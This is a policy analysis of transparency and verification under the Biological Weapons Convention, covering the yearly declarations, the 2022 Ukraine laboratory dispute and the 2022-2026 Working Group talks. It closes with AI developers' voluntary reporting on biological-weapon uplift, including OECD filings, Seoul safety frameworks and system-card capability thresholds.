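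Many interviewees worried about false or missing information. They expected governments to leave out anything incriminating, and several suspected particular states of doing so. Some thought governments rarely declared anything readers couldn't find elsewhere. Interviewees also described honest errors. Officials in different countries mean different things by "biodefence", translators choose different words for the same term, and a ministry with two people can't check what forty laboratories tell it.

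A reader who finds a gap usually can't tell what caused it. If a state lists three defence laboratories one year and two the next, it may have closed one, reclassified it, forgotten to list it or hidden it. Only a few delegations told the team that they had raised such questions privately. A government that invoked Article V over a missing laboratory would seem to be making an accusation.

The interviewees also thought that even an accurate return reveals less than it used to. The forms date from a time when a weapons programme meant large buildings and many staff, so floor area and headcounts were useful clues. Scientists can now do much of the same work in a small laboratory. Governments still report disease outbreaks and scientific papers once a year, though both now appear online within days.

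### Who reads them

In the Unit's poll of contact points, 29% said they never looked at other states' returns, 30% said hardly ever, 34% said sometimes, and 7%, or about four people out of 60, said regularly.

The poll probably understates how much the largest powers read. The officials at the workshop fill in the forms, while the people who look for signs of a weapons programme work in defence ministries and intelligence agencies and would not normally attend. For most members, though, the contact point is the person best placed to read the returns, and probably nobody else reads them. Interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that even wealthy governments read only a few returns, usually those from neighbours, partners or states they suspect.

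Translation is an obstacle to reading the returns. About two thirds of those from 2017 to 2021 were in English, and the rest were in the other five official languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate that human translation would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the Convention's annual budget. The platform's machine translation works only on public returns, because the software belongs to an outside company.

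Most returns are not public. Between 35% and 40% were public each year from 2017 to 2021. Shearer and colleagues found 31 public returns out of 104 in 2023, or 30%, and in August 2025 the share was 35%. More states file now, but the public share has not grown. University researchers and campaign groups, who have more time to read returns than most foreign ministries, can see current ones from only about one member state in five.

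Some of the secrecy may be accidental. Several interviewees suspected that governments had ticked "restricted" years ago and never reconsidered. Others pointed out that the same governments publish equally sensitive material in reports to health bodies. Delegates suggested letting states restrict individual forms instead of whole returns. A government could then hide the addresses of its defence laboratories and still publish information about its laws and vaccine plants.

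In the poll, 77% of respondents saw value in members discussing the returns. Discussion would give officials a reason to read the returns and to write them carefully. Some of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed feared that states would treat any review as an audit and stop filing, so they wanted questions to be asked informally, as requests for context.

### What an unchecked declaration proves

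Suppose the Convention had 200 members and 10 of them, or 5%, were secretly making weapons. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) A government that is breaking the treaty is unlikely to admit it on the form, so all 200 file clean returns, meaning ones that contain nothing suspicious. After reading one of these returns, a reader should still put the chance that the state is cheating at 5%.

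The result depends on states that cheat filing as often as other states. The two proven cases fit that assumption fairly well, though two is a small sample. The Soviet Union filed every year while Biopreparat was at work, and Iraq sent in its first return in 1993, two years before it admitted its programme. If cheats did file less often, a missing return would be a warning sign, but usually a false one, because most missing returns come from small, poor states.

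Now suppose that other states check the returns and that the checks expose some share of the false ones. If *p* is the share of members that cheat and *d* is the chance that a check exposes a false return, the chance that a state with a clean, unexposed return is cheating is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

With *p* at 5%, the results are:

| Chance that checks expose a false return | Cheats still undetected | Chance that a clean return is false |
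|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| 30% | 7 of 197 | about 3.6% |
| 80% | 2 of 192 | about 1% |

Checks that miss most cheats therefore add only a little confidence, and it takes good ones to bring the doubt down to a fifth of what it was. The chance of exposure is also a product of several steps. Somebody has to read the return, notice that something is wrong and then find out why. If half the false returns got a careful reader, four in ten of those readers noticed something, and half of them could follow it up, the chance would be

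0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%,

and the doubt about a clean return would fall only from 5% to about 4.5%. Given the poll, one careful reader for every two returns looks generous.

The table also assumes that checks never lead to suspicion of an honest state. If they did so for 2% of the 190 honest members, about four states would be wrongly suspected. Checks that exposed 30% of cheats would catch three, so more than half of the suspected states would be innocent. Any system of checks therefore needs a way to clear states as well as accuse them.

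The example leaves out deterrence and the ways others can use a false return once new evidence appears. A government that expected exposure might never start a programme, and then the 5% would shrink. These are good reasons to keep the declarations, but both depend on someone eventually checking them. The rise from 35 returns to 113 does not by itself make any single return more believable.

### Visits by invitation

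Because members could not agree on inspections, some governments have invited foreign experts to look at their laboratories. France proposed these peer reviews in 2011 and hosted a trial in Paris in December 2013. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg reviewed one another in 2015, and Germany and Morocco later hosted visits. The host chooses the site, the dates and what the visitors may see.

Georgia provided the hardest test. Russia had for years made accusations about the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory near Tbilisi that the United States paid for, and in the autumn of 2018 Russian officials claimed that it might be conducting lethal experiments on people. That November Georgia invited experts from other member states to tour the centre and question its staff. Experts from 17 countries came and reported seeing nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. Russia declined its invitation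 and kept making the accusation.

Visitors on a short, announced tour could not have ruled out a hidden programme, as the British and American teams learned at Biopreparat. But they could check specific claims, such as whether the building had areas that staff would not open. Governments with no strong view could rely on colleagues who had been there, though the visit did not persuade those that didn't want to be convinced.

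In the worked example, peer reviews hardly change the chance of exposure, because a state with a secret programme wouldn't volunteer or would offer a clean site. They are more useful as practice, because hosts and visitors learn how much they can show without giving away secrets. Members disagree even about their value as practice. CBW Events reports that in August 2025 some delegations wanted the Working Group's text to mention voluntary visits and others opposed it. Supporters see the visits as a way to try out ideas for verification, while opponents think they distract members from negotiating a binding system.

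### The dispute over laboratories in Ukraine

The declarations faced their most serious test in 2022. In March, within two weeks of invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that the United States had been financing biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The American defence department had in fact paid to improve 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health sites over about two decades, through a programme that began by securing leftover Soviet weapons and materials. The UN's head of disarmament told the Security Council that she knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

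The United States had filed every year since 1987 and Ukraine every year since 2010, but their returns did little to settle Russia's accusations against them. Ukraine had no laboratory at the highest safety level, so it did not have to describe in detail the laboratories Russia was talking about. The forms also have no place for military research that one state pays for in another. Because nobody had checked the returns, the United States and Ukraine could not use them to prove their innocence, and Russia could present anything missing from them as evidence of concealment.

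In June, Russia asked for a consultative meeting under Article V of the Convention, and members met in Geneva in late August and early September. Russia asked about contracts, microbe samples sent abroad, and gaps in the American returns. The United States and Ukraine answered at length. Most of the delegations that spoke rejected the accusation or found the answers adequate, while a few sided with Russia. The meeting could not reach a finding because members, including Russia, decide by consensus. Its final report noted that the members had not agreed.

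In October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed a commission of the Council's members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal. Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto.

The members adopted the declarations in 1986 to reduce suspicion, but in 2022 the declarations neither stopped a false accusation nor helped the accused refute it. Supporters could fairly say that they were never meant to decide such a case. The accusation was part of Russia's justification for a war, and no declaration would have led Russia to withdraw it. But some of the states that abstained might have given a firmer answer if an impartial body had already visited the laboratories and reported on them.

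Russia proposed a form on military biological work abroad in 2020, before the invasion, and has pressed for it since. The request is reasonable on its face, since a state that wanted to hide weapons research could place it abroad. Several of the people whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought the proposal was politically motivated, and feared that it would make ordinary health assistance look sinister and discourage poorer countries from accepting it. One interviewee wanted the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously because it came from Russia, which might misuse the answers. CBW Events reports that in August 2026 Russia was still pressing the Working Group for wording that would commit members to consider the proposal.

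## The working group set up in 2022 and where it stands in December 2026

The Ninth Review Conference opened in Geneva in late November 2022, less than four weeks after the Security Council rejected Russia's proposal to investigate the Ukrainian laboratories. Members nevertheless agreed by consensus to take up verification again, 21 years after the protocol talks collapsed, and set up a Working Group to propose ways of strengthening the Convention. By the end of August 2026 the Group had held 55 days of substantive work, and delegates had accepted about 93.5% of its draft report at least informally. Its tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. On verification, delegates are proposing a further working group that would report to the Review Conference due in 2032, so the Convention will not gain inspectors even if they finish the report.

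### What members asked the Group to do

The 2022 conference told the Group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", and to recommend them to the members. It named seven topics:

- cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation, meaning the laws and controls each state adopts at home
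- assistance under Article VII to a state that a violation has put in danger
- organisation, institutions and finance

This mandate is weaker than the one members gave the Ad Hoc Group in 1994, which had to produce a legally binding agreement. The Working Group can only make recommendations, which a Review Conference then has to adopt. It also had much less time. Members gave it 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026, or 60 in all, while the Ad Hoc Group sometimes used 15 days in a single session. Both groups worked by consensus.

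The conference also decided in principle to create one mechanism to review science and technology and another to support cooperation under Article X, and it asked the Group to design both. In his farewell speech, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, recalled that members had been close to establishing them in 2022 but were not ready, according to the United Nations transcript. In August 2026 delegates reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would mirror each other, which CBW Events took as a sign of how closely governments connect them.

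### How the draft reached 93.5 per cent

The conference had urged the Group to finish before the end of 2025. The first chairman, Flavio Soares Damico of Brazil, moved to another post in 2024, and Frederico Meyer, also of Brazil, replaced him. In August 2025 Meyer circulated a "rolling text" that combined what delegates had drafted on the separate topics, and by 1 October he had a draft final report.

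In December 2025 delegates read through the draft together. On the second day Meyer moved them into a side room and kept them there until nine in the evening (CBW Events, *Slow reading*, 2025). When the session closed they were starting page 21 of 29. Members then moved five days of the August 2026 session forward to February, when they made modest progress.

The secretariat colours the draft text green where delegates have accepted it in a formal meeting and yellow where they have accepted it only in informal consultations. The rest is uncoloured, with disputed wording in square brackets. Meyer planned to begin the August 2026 session by turning yellow text green, but a delegate objected to the first yellow paragraph, and delegates then held back several others. Meyer asked them what the point of informal consultations was if they could not repeat their agreement in a formal meeting.

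He then sent delegates into small groups, each with a diplomat from one or two countries to broker a text. This worked better, although some delegations had only one person in Geneva and could not follow several groups at once. The green share rose from 90.6% on the Tuesday to 93.1% on the Friday afternoon, or 2.5 percentage points in four days. At that pace, five days in December would bring it to

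93.1 + 5 × (2.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 96%.

Negotiations could move faster in December, because delegates are consulting between sessions and diplomats often settle when time is nearly up. But a consensus report requires agreement on all of its text, and the paragraphs still open are the ones governments care about most. The 93.5% figure that the Implementation Support Unit gave at the close includes text marked either green or yellow.

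None of the green text is final either. Delegates accept each paragraph *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. If they don't, no government has to stand by any paragraph it accepted. For example, the whole section on the yearly declarations is now green, but it will lapse if delegates fail to agree in December on who may pay into a fund for laboratory cooperation. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the meeting on 20 August, Meyer told delegates, "I have no doubt that in December delegations will open the green text".

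Governments follow this practice because they trade concessions across topics. India's delegate pointed out that nobody wants to be seen giving way on one topic before knowing what they will get on the others. The practice also lets any government hold up topics on which it has no complaint.

### What would change in the declarations

The section on declarations in the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft would do most to help governments that find the forms too hard. The Implementation Support Unit would set up a regular training programme, improve the electronic platform and run an informal network of experts to help with returns. A government that could not complete a full return would submit part of one "as an interim measure" and work up to the rest. Members would also report the international assistance projects they take part in.

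Under the draft, the Unit could compile factual information about the returns to help members identify "overall trends and national implementation needs". This is a slightly larger role than it has now, but the Unit still could not judge whether an answer was true or ask a government about a gap. The draft does nothing to make members read one another's returns, or to open the roughly two thirds that are closed to the public.

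Members would start a review of the forms at the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 and repeat it once in every five-year cycle. This would be an improvement, since nobody has revised the forms since 2011. Delegates disagreed about which changes the review should consider. In February 2026 they could not agree whether to list past proposals, and in August Russia still wanted the text to cover existing proposals, including its own proposal for a form on military laboratories abroad. Other governments wanted room for voluntary transparency measures, such as visits by invitation.

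Peru's delegate drafted a text to balance the two. The United States and Iran both asked for more time, but delegates accepted the text that afternoon. The October draft had already included the voluntary measures and an online collection of lessons from them, on the understanding that the measures are "not a substitute for verification".

The most important change to the declarations, making them compulsory, is not in this section. The October draft left it, among other subjects, to the proposed group on verification.

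### A new group on verification

Members would set up an "open-ended" working group, meaning one that any member may join. In the October 2025 draft, its task was to develop, with a view to establishing them, measures for building confidence and for "detecting and deterring non-compliance". That is more ambitious than the task of the VEREX experts in the early 1990s, who could only identify and examine possible measures. The draft listed what the group should cover:

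- on-site and off-site checks that are practicable and cost-effective
- mandatory declarations, which would fit alongside the voluntary ones
- scientific advances that could make checks work better or make new ones possible
- the way different measures reinforce one another
- the institutions needed, possibly including a dedicated agency
- rapid investigation of alleged breaches
- the training of a pool of experts from every region

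Several of these revive old work. VEREX had found that measures work best in combination, and the 2001 text provided for compulsory declarations and an agency. The October draft would let members reconsider measures that earlier bodies had identified. It also encouraged them to run trial inspections with industry and send the results to the group, as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had done in the 1990s. Trials would be more useful this time if some hosts tried to hide something.

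On 21 August 2026, delegates replaced two disputed entries in the list with three that follow the structure of Article I. According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch facilitator explained that one covers prohibited activities, another agents and toxins "including quantities", and the last equipment and means of delivery. He said they had tried not to prescribe too much of what the experts should discuss.

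The wording matters because Russia spent years in the 1990s trying to define compliance by fixed thresholds. The new entries list quantities only as a subject for discussion and tie them to the Convention's own prohibitions, which preserves the general purpose criterion. Under these headings, the experts could ask everything that matters about the vaccine plant with 80 unexplained days: what the staff were doing, how much they grew and what equipment they had. Most of the list is now marked green.

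The dispute over legally binding measures is still open. The October draft of the new group's mandate included the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which the United States had accepted in 2022 along with everyone else. On the first day of the August session, the American delegation raised questions about the phrase. Three days later, the Dutch facilitator still listed as a difficulty the question of whether any arrangement under discussion could be legally binding.

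Russia responded by withholding agreement elsewhere. According to the United Nations transcript of 18 August, *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, its delegate refused to confirm several paragraphs on the science mechanism until other delegations had confirmed paragraph 16 of the main annex. Judging by the order of the draft, paragraph 16 probably contains the new group's mandate. Russia's delegate complained that others had already accepted the wording informally. Meyer answered that Russia seemed to be the only delegation holding out on the paragraph under discussion.

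The phrase would not oblige the group to propose a treaty, and the United States could block one anyway because the group would work by consensus. But if the phrase were deleted, a delegate could object that any discussion of a treaty lay outside the mandate. Supporters of a binding agreement have the stronger case on substance. Inspectors need a legal right to enter a site, companies need legal protection for their secrets, and after 39 years of voluntary declarations about two in five members do not file. A government that doubts biology can be verified at all may disagree, since it could face years of meetings that end, as in 2001, with a text it is blamed for rejecting.

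India asked instead that any verification arrangement treat all members in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". It has long objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for allowing only five states to have nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention makes no such distinction, but equal treatment would still be hard to work out for inspections. If every state received the same number of visits, inspectors would see a much larger share of a small country's laboratories than of America's. If visits were allocated by number of laboratories, most would go to a few rich countries.

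The timetable may be the plan's largest weakness. CBW Events (2025) describes two phases. The first would include the two mechanisms and the verification group, and the second, its author hopes, would include substantive negotiations. The first phase would produce results for the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. If members then opened negotiations and took no longer than the Ad Hoc Group's six and a half years, they would have a treaty text around 2039, which governments would still have to ratify.

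In August Meyer said that the Group might have to find ways for the 2027 conference to put some of its decisions into effect at once, so that members would not have to wait until 2032. That is feasible for training courses and a science panel but not for inspections, because there is no agreement yet on what the inspectors would do.

### Science advice and the fight over consensus

The science mechanism would give members a regular source of technical advice, which they have never had. Governments would nominate experts, who would serve in a personal capacity on a Review Group that met in Geneva for four days a year. A smaller Reporting Committee would write the reports, and members could set up temporary groups on particular subjects.

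Mirror biology is one subject such a panel might take up. Some researchers are studying biological molecules that are mirror images of those in nature, and others worry that whole organisms might eventually be built from them. At a side event in August, Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security presented the subject to delegates and discussed tracking it through the science mechanism and the yearly declarations. Meyer opened the same session by citing reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not seen before in nature. AI developers also briefed delegates that week. Members have no standing body to advise them on which of these developments deserve attention.

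Governments disagreed about who should receive the advice and when. Russia, Iran and Cuba wanted it to go to the Review Conference, which meets about every five years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany wanted annual reports. The British delegate said that a mechanism for emerging scientific issues that "saves up five annual reports" for one conference would lose much of its value. He was surely right, given how quickly AI has changed since 2022. On 19 August a group led by Pakistan found a compromise under which the Review Group will report to members each year and the Review Conference will receive a five-year compilation.

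A larger dispute is over Russia's wish to include the words "by consensus" in the paragraphs on how the new bodies take decisions. Germany wanted to keep the words in square brackets, and Meyer set the question aside so that delegates could get on with the rest. Under a strict consensus rule, one government could hold up the choice of a chairperson or the approval of a new topic. Russia's worry is understandable, since outvoted governments could face reports written by experts they had opposed. But consensus meant that Russia could block a finding against its own accusation in 2022, and it would let any member keep an awkward subject away from the experts.

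Meyer also set aside the question of what the yearly meeting of members may decide. Some governments want that meeting to do things such as consider reports or replace experts who leave. Russia objected even to a few words that would have let the meeting fill vacancies. If only the Review Conference can decide something, members may have to wait up to five years for a decision.

Several smaller disagreements over the science mechanism concerned its experts. The American delegation would not accept any reference to geographical or gender balance among them, and on 18 August it was the only one that refused to join a consensus on the wording. Russia and Iran accepted a reference to geography but preferred "equal opportunities" for men and women to the usual UN phrase, "gender balance", which Spain, Cuba, Panama and others defended. Delegates also could not say what should happen if an expert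 concealed a conflict of interest.

The United States and China clashed over the Tianjin guidelines, a model code of conduct for scientists, named after the Chinese city. The October draft welcomed them as a useful example for voluntary use. In August the American delegate proposed deleting the sentence, Iran suggested "take note", and China said it had already moved from "endorse" to "acknowledge" and would accept nothing weaker. The guidelines would remain voluntary whichever verb the delegates chose.

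### Cooperation, export controls and money

Under the proposed Article X mechanism, members would match offers of help with requests. The October 2025 draft provided for an Advisory Group open to all members and a small Steering Group to recommend a programme of projects, with the Review Conference in overall charge. It also included a network of laboratories to share expertise and arrange training. Members would finance projects through a trust fund. For many developing countries, the mechanism is the most tangible thing the Convention could offer, and Iran has insisted that delegates treat it and the other topics on the 2022 list equally.

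In the working group, importers and exporters have resumed their old dispute over export controls under the heading of "unilateral coercive measures", which roughly means trade and economic sanctions.

In August, India and Norway tried to broker a text between the two sides. It called on members to make sure that their rules on international transfers "are consistent with the Convention". China, Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted the sentence to mention Article X, which promises exchange. The United States, France, Germany and Japan preferred to leave it general, and Meyer agreed, arguing that the Convention includes all its articles and that naming one diminishes the others. He is right as a matter of law, but the fermenter seller and the refused buyer would read the sentence differently, with the buyer citing Article X and the seller citing the ban on transfers in Article III.

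On 21 August the American delegate offered to accept the mention of Article X if members added a paragraph that also named Article III. Cuba said this would open a Pandora's box, and China saw no direct relation between the two articles. Iran replied by proposing a paragraph from the 2011 Review Conference to discourage members from using Article III to restrict peaceful transfers. Meyer said "Here comes the Christmas tree", his usual complaint about delegates who keep adding to a text.

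Delegates accepted part of the compromise that day, recalling what earlier Review Conferences had said about restrictions on transfers and urging members not to hamper one another's economic or technological development. The sentence on export rules stayed open, as did the wording on the Advisory Group's reports on how cooperation is going. The United States and Germany wanted to say that the group "may" report, Iran wanted "will", and the brokers had proposed "should".

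India's delegate said that everyone in the small-group talks, including the Americans and the Iranians, could accept the wording on Article X, even if they did not like it. This suggests that a settlement is possible and that some governments are withholding their agreement to trade it for something else.

Delegations have divided along different lines over money. India pointed out that contributions to the trust fund were originally going to be mandatory for every member, and that delegates had made them voluntary to win consensus. The fund therefore depends on donors. The European Union is an obvious one, but it is not a member of the Convention, and the American delegation has resisted wording that would let the fund accept money from anyone except member states. CBW Events reports that every other delegation that spoke favoured a wider pool of donors, and that the Americans did not make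 their concerns clear. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not.

Excluding the EU would be strange, since it already pays for much of the Convention's training and helped bring 33 experts from developing countries to Geneva for this session. Canada and South Africa were brokering the question but had not reached an agreement by the end of the session. France and Sweden, usually on the same side, disagreed about the role donors should have in the Steering Group.

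The draft would also expand the Implementation Support Unit from four staff to seven, although the three new staff would support two mechanisms as well as the declarations. To strengthen the Convention's finances, members would adopt five-year budgets with 5% added for contingencies, and could offer a payment plan to any state three years behind on its payments. The draft still lists an independent agency only as something to "explore".

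### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, while diplomats in Geneva were arguing over whether to study verification, US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. Meyer's draft report, issued eight days later, did not include such a system in its recommendations on verification, though the proposed group could take it up under the topic of scientific advances.

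The American follow-up at the August 2026 session was modest. UNODA's programme lists a lunchtime event on 19 August, organised by the United States and Germany, on using AI tools to strengthen the Convention. The panel was to discuss "near-term, practical applications" and then longer-term possibilities for when AI models are more mature and the necessary data is easier to obtain. The description does not mention verification, but data is the right obstacle to name, since its supply limits what any such system could do, however capable the model.

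AI could help with the declarations as they are. Software could translate them, including the restricted ones if members allowed it, and combine thirty-nine years of forms in different languages and layouts into one table. It could flag unexplained changes from one year to the next, or work that a laboratory's scientists have described in papers but its government has not declared. Hardly anyone has time to do this today. Honest governments could also run the same check before filing and correct their own mistakes.

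The earlier worked example gives an idea of how much this would add. It had 200 members, 10 of them secretly making weapons, and all of them filing clean returns. Half the false returns got a careful reader, four in ten of those readers noticed something, and half of those could follow it up, so checks exposed 10% of the cheats. If software read every return, the figure would be

1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%,

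and the chance that a clean return was false would fall from about 4.5% to 4%. If the software were also twice as good as people at noticing problems, checks would expose 40% of cheats, and the chance would fall to about 3%. Those gains are worth having for the price of some computing. But the last factor, following up, does not depend on software. Someone still has to ask the government a question and get a truthful answer or a look inside the building.

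It is generous to assume that a program would notice false returns, because cheats choose what to write, and a short form with consistent false answers gives a program nothing to find. A sensitive program would also flag innocent states. If it flagged eight in ten of 10 false returns and one in ten of 190 honest ones, officials would have 8 guilty states and 19 innocent ones to investigate.

A better use would be to compare declarations with information that the declaring government doesn't control, as the inspectors in Iraq did with suppliers' records. A program could compare shipping records, company accounts, scientific papers and satellite images for many countries at once. However, companies and governments hold the most useful records, and the Convention gives nobody a right to see them. The method would work worst against a country that, like the Soviet Union, makes its own supplies.

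If the United States ran the system, Russia and China would have no more reason to accept its findings than most governments had to accept Russia's claims about Ukraine in 2022. For a jointly run system, members would have to agree on the model, the data and a way for the accused state to reproduce the result, and they would have to authorize the Implementation Support Unit or some new body to operate it. All of this would require consensus in the forum where members have been unable to agree on the word "may". An American system could run without their consent and still be useful to American intelligence, but members could not jointly rely on it for verification.

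### What happens in December

At the end of the August session, on his last working day in Geneva, Bencini said he was optimistic and the Group had made huge progress, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He said members would then be back in 2021, before the Working Group existed, because they would not repeat what they had done.

Bencini's main point is hard to dispute, though he may have exaggerated somewhat, since he had presided over the Group's creation and wanted delegates to feel the pressure. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Convention's meetings since 2006, doubts that the 2027 Review Conference could achieve much after a failure, since many governments would not want to spend four more years on an unproductive process. Some individual delegates are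 already wondering about other forums, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, under which states could work on investigating alleged use without bargaining over Article X. That would leave out secret production, which was the problem in both the Soviet and the Iraqi cases.

Guthrie counts Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority were broadly supportive. The two countries' ministers met a week before the August session and agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including this one. But in August the United States also held out, on at least as many points as either of them: legally binding measures, the Tianjin guidelines, the make-up of the expert bodies and European Union funding.

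None of the three has said it wants the Group to fail. If the Group failed, Iran would lose the Article X mechanism, Russia the verification talks it says it wants, and the United States the annual science reports it argued for in August. A likely compromise would be a report with vaguer wording on export rules and legally binding measures, which would leave those disputes to the bodies it creates. That would be worth having if the science panel and the larger support unit start work in 2027, though verification would then depend on a group with the same members and the same consensus rule.

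According to UNODA, the Working Group will hold its final session from 7 to 11 December 2026 in the Tempus Building of the Palais des Nations. The members' yearly meeting follows on 14 to 16 December and must set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, whether or not the Working Group has given it a report.

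## What is already declared about AI and weapons assistance, 2023 to 2026

AI developers already publish a good deal about whether their systems could help someone make a weapon. The largest developers often give more detail than governments do on the Convention's forms. But each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of its own tests, and can change both from one model to the next. The European Union and some American states have recently made part of this reporting mandatory. Governments declare almost nothing about AI to one another.

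### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 drew up a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, in what became known as the Hiroshima process. It then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to find ways of monitoring whether organisations followed the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened to filers in February 2025. It closely resembles the confidence-building measures (CBMs), except that companies file instead of governments. Both use a standard form that is voluntary and due every year, and nobody checks the answers.

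The current version of the OECD's reporting form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, dates from May 2026 and has seven sections, on subjects from security to the labelling of AI-made content. A company first ticks a box if it sets extra safety measures for models that reach dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It then explains in its own words how it decides when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable". A company with no formal thresholds may describe how it makes such decisions instead. Further questions cover outside testers, the involvement of national AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models), and who can approve a release.

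All of these questions are about policy. The form has no place to list the company's models or to report whether a particular model reached a threshold. A developer could answer every question truthfully without disclosing that it had built a dangerous system, much as Form G of the CBMs lists a vaccine plant's address but not its output.

In the first version, companies answered in free text, and some wrote very little. When asked how it classifies risks, Anthropic (2025) referred readers to a page on its website. The new version replaces some of the free text with multiple choice, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This makes answers easier to compare, but it also makes it easier for companies to answer without much thought.

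The OECD published 25 reports in the first round, all in 2025, and 35 in the second round by the end of November 2026.

| Country of the filer | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Others | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

French organisations probably joined because France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched the new version in Paris. However, we can learn little about dangerous models from the larger total, because the second-round filers include a Korean preparatory school and the company that runs the Paris metro. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have filed in both rounds, but Meta and xAI have filed in neither. No Chinese organisation has filed, and the OECD accepts reports only from eligible jurisdictions.

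Some filers have already lapsed. At least 15 of the first 25 had reported again by the end of November, but Amazon, whose only report was more than a year old, had not. In May, the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version. Six months later, about 20 had done so, but Amazon and the French developer Mistral had not. Governments also often lapse in filing their CBMs.

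OECD staff check that the filer is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* allows them to remove a company from the public list if it turns out to have given inaccurate information or acted against its own report. The CBMs have no such penalty, but the OECD would have to learn of false answers from somebody else.

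The OECD (2025) analysed the first round of reports in September 2025 and concluded that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It plans another review based on reports received by 1 September 2026. The Japanese ministry also read the first-round reports, to write a guide for newcomers. Both were looking for good practice that others could copy rather than for problems. Journalists and researchers can look for problems themselves, because every report is public in full. By contrast, governments restrict about two thirds of CBM returns.

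### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed commitments on AI safety, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists others that signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for severe risks and explains how the company will keep its models below them. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits the companies to be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments.

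The frameworks were due in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. More companies published later, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by December 2025. That is 60%, the same share as the Convention members that filed a CBM return in 2024.

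According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the companies that had published no safety policy were 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (all Chinese), Mistral, the American company Inflection, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the 12 published frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores all 12 against 65 criteria, with a median of about 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The paper also finds many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. This matters more than the low scores, because an inspector cannot check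 compliance with a promise that has no definite content.

The frameworks have since become fuller, partly because legal deadlines were approaching. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, says they have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development at certain danger levels.

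A company can do this without anyone else's agreement, whereas any member of the Convention can block a change to the CBM forms.

### Anthropic's declaration

When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document on what the model can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards it added. A system card is the closest thing in AI to a declaration about a particular facility.

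Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its card for an earlier model explains that a model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while a model at CB-2 could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, places the model at CB-1 but below CB-2. It says that Opus 5.5 shares several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below CB-2, and that Anthropic is releasing it with the same expanded biological safeguards it had put on two earlier models.

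The judgement about CB-2 rests partly on exercises in which teams of experts work on difficult problems with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. One exercise was on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another was on rare-earth elements. Participants had 16 hours, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it. The comparable estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged what was new or important.

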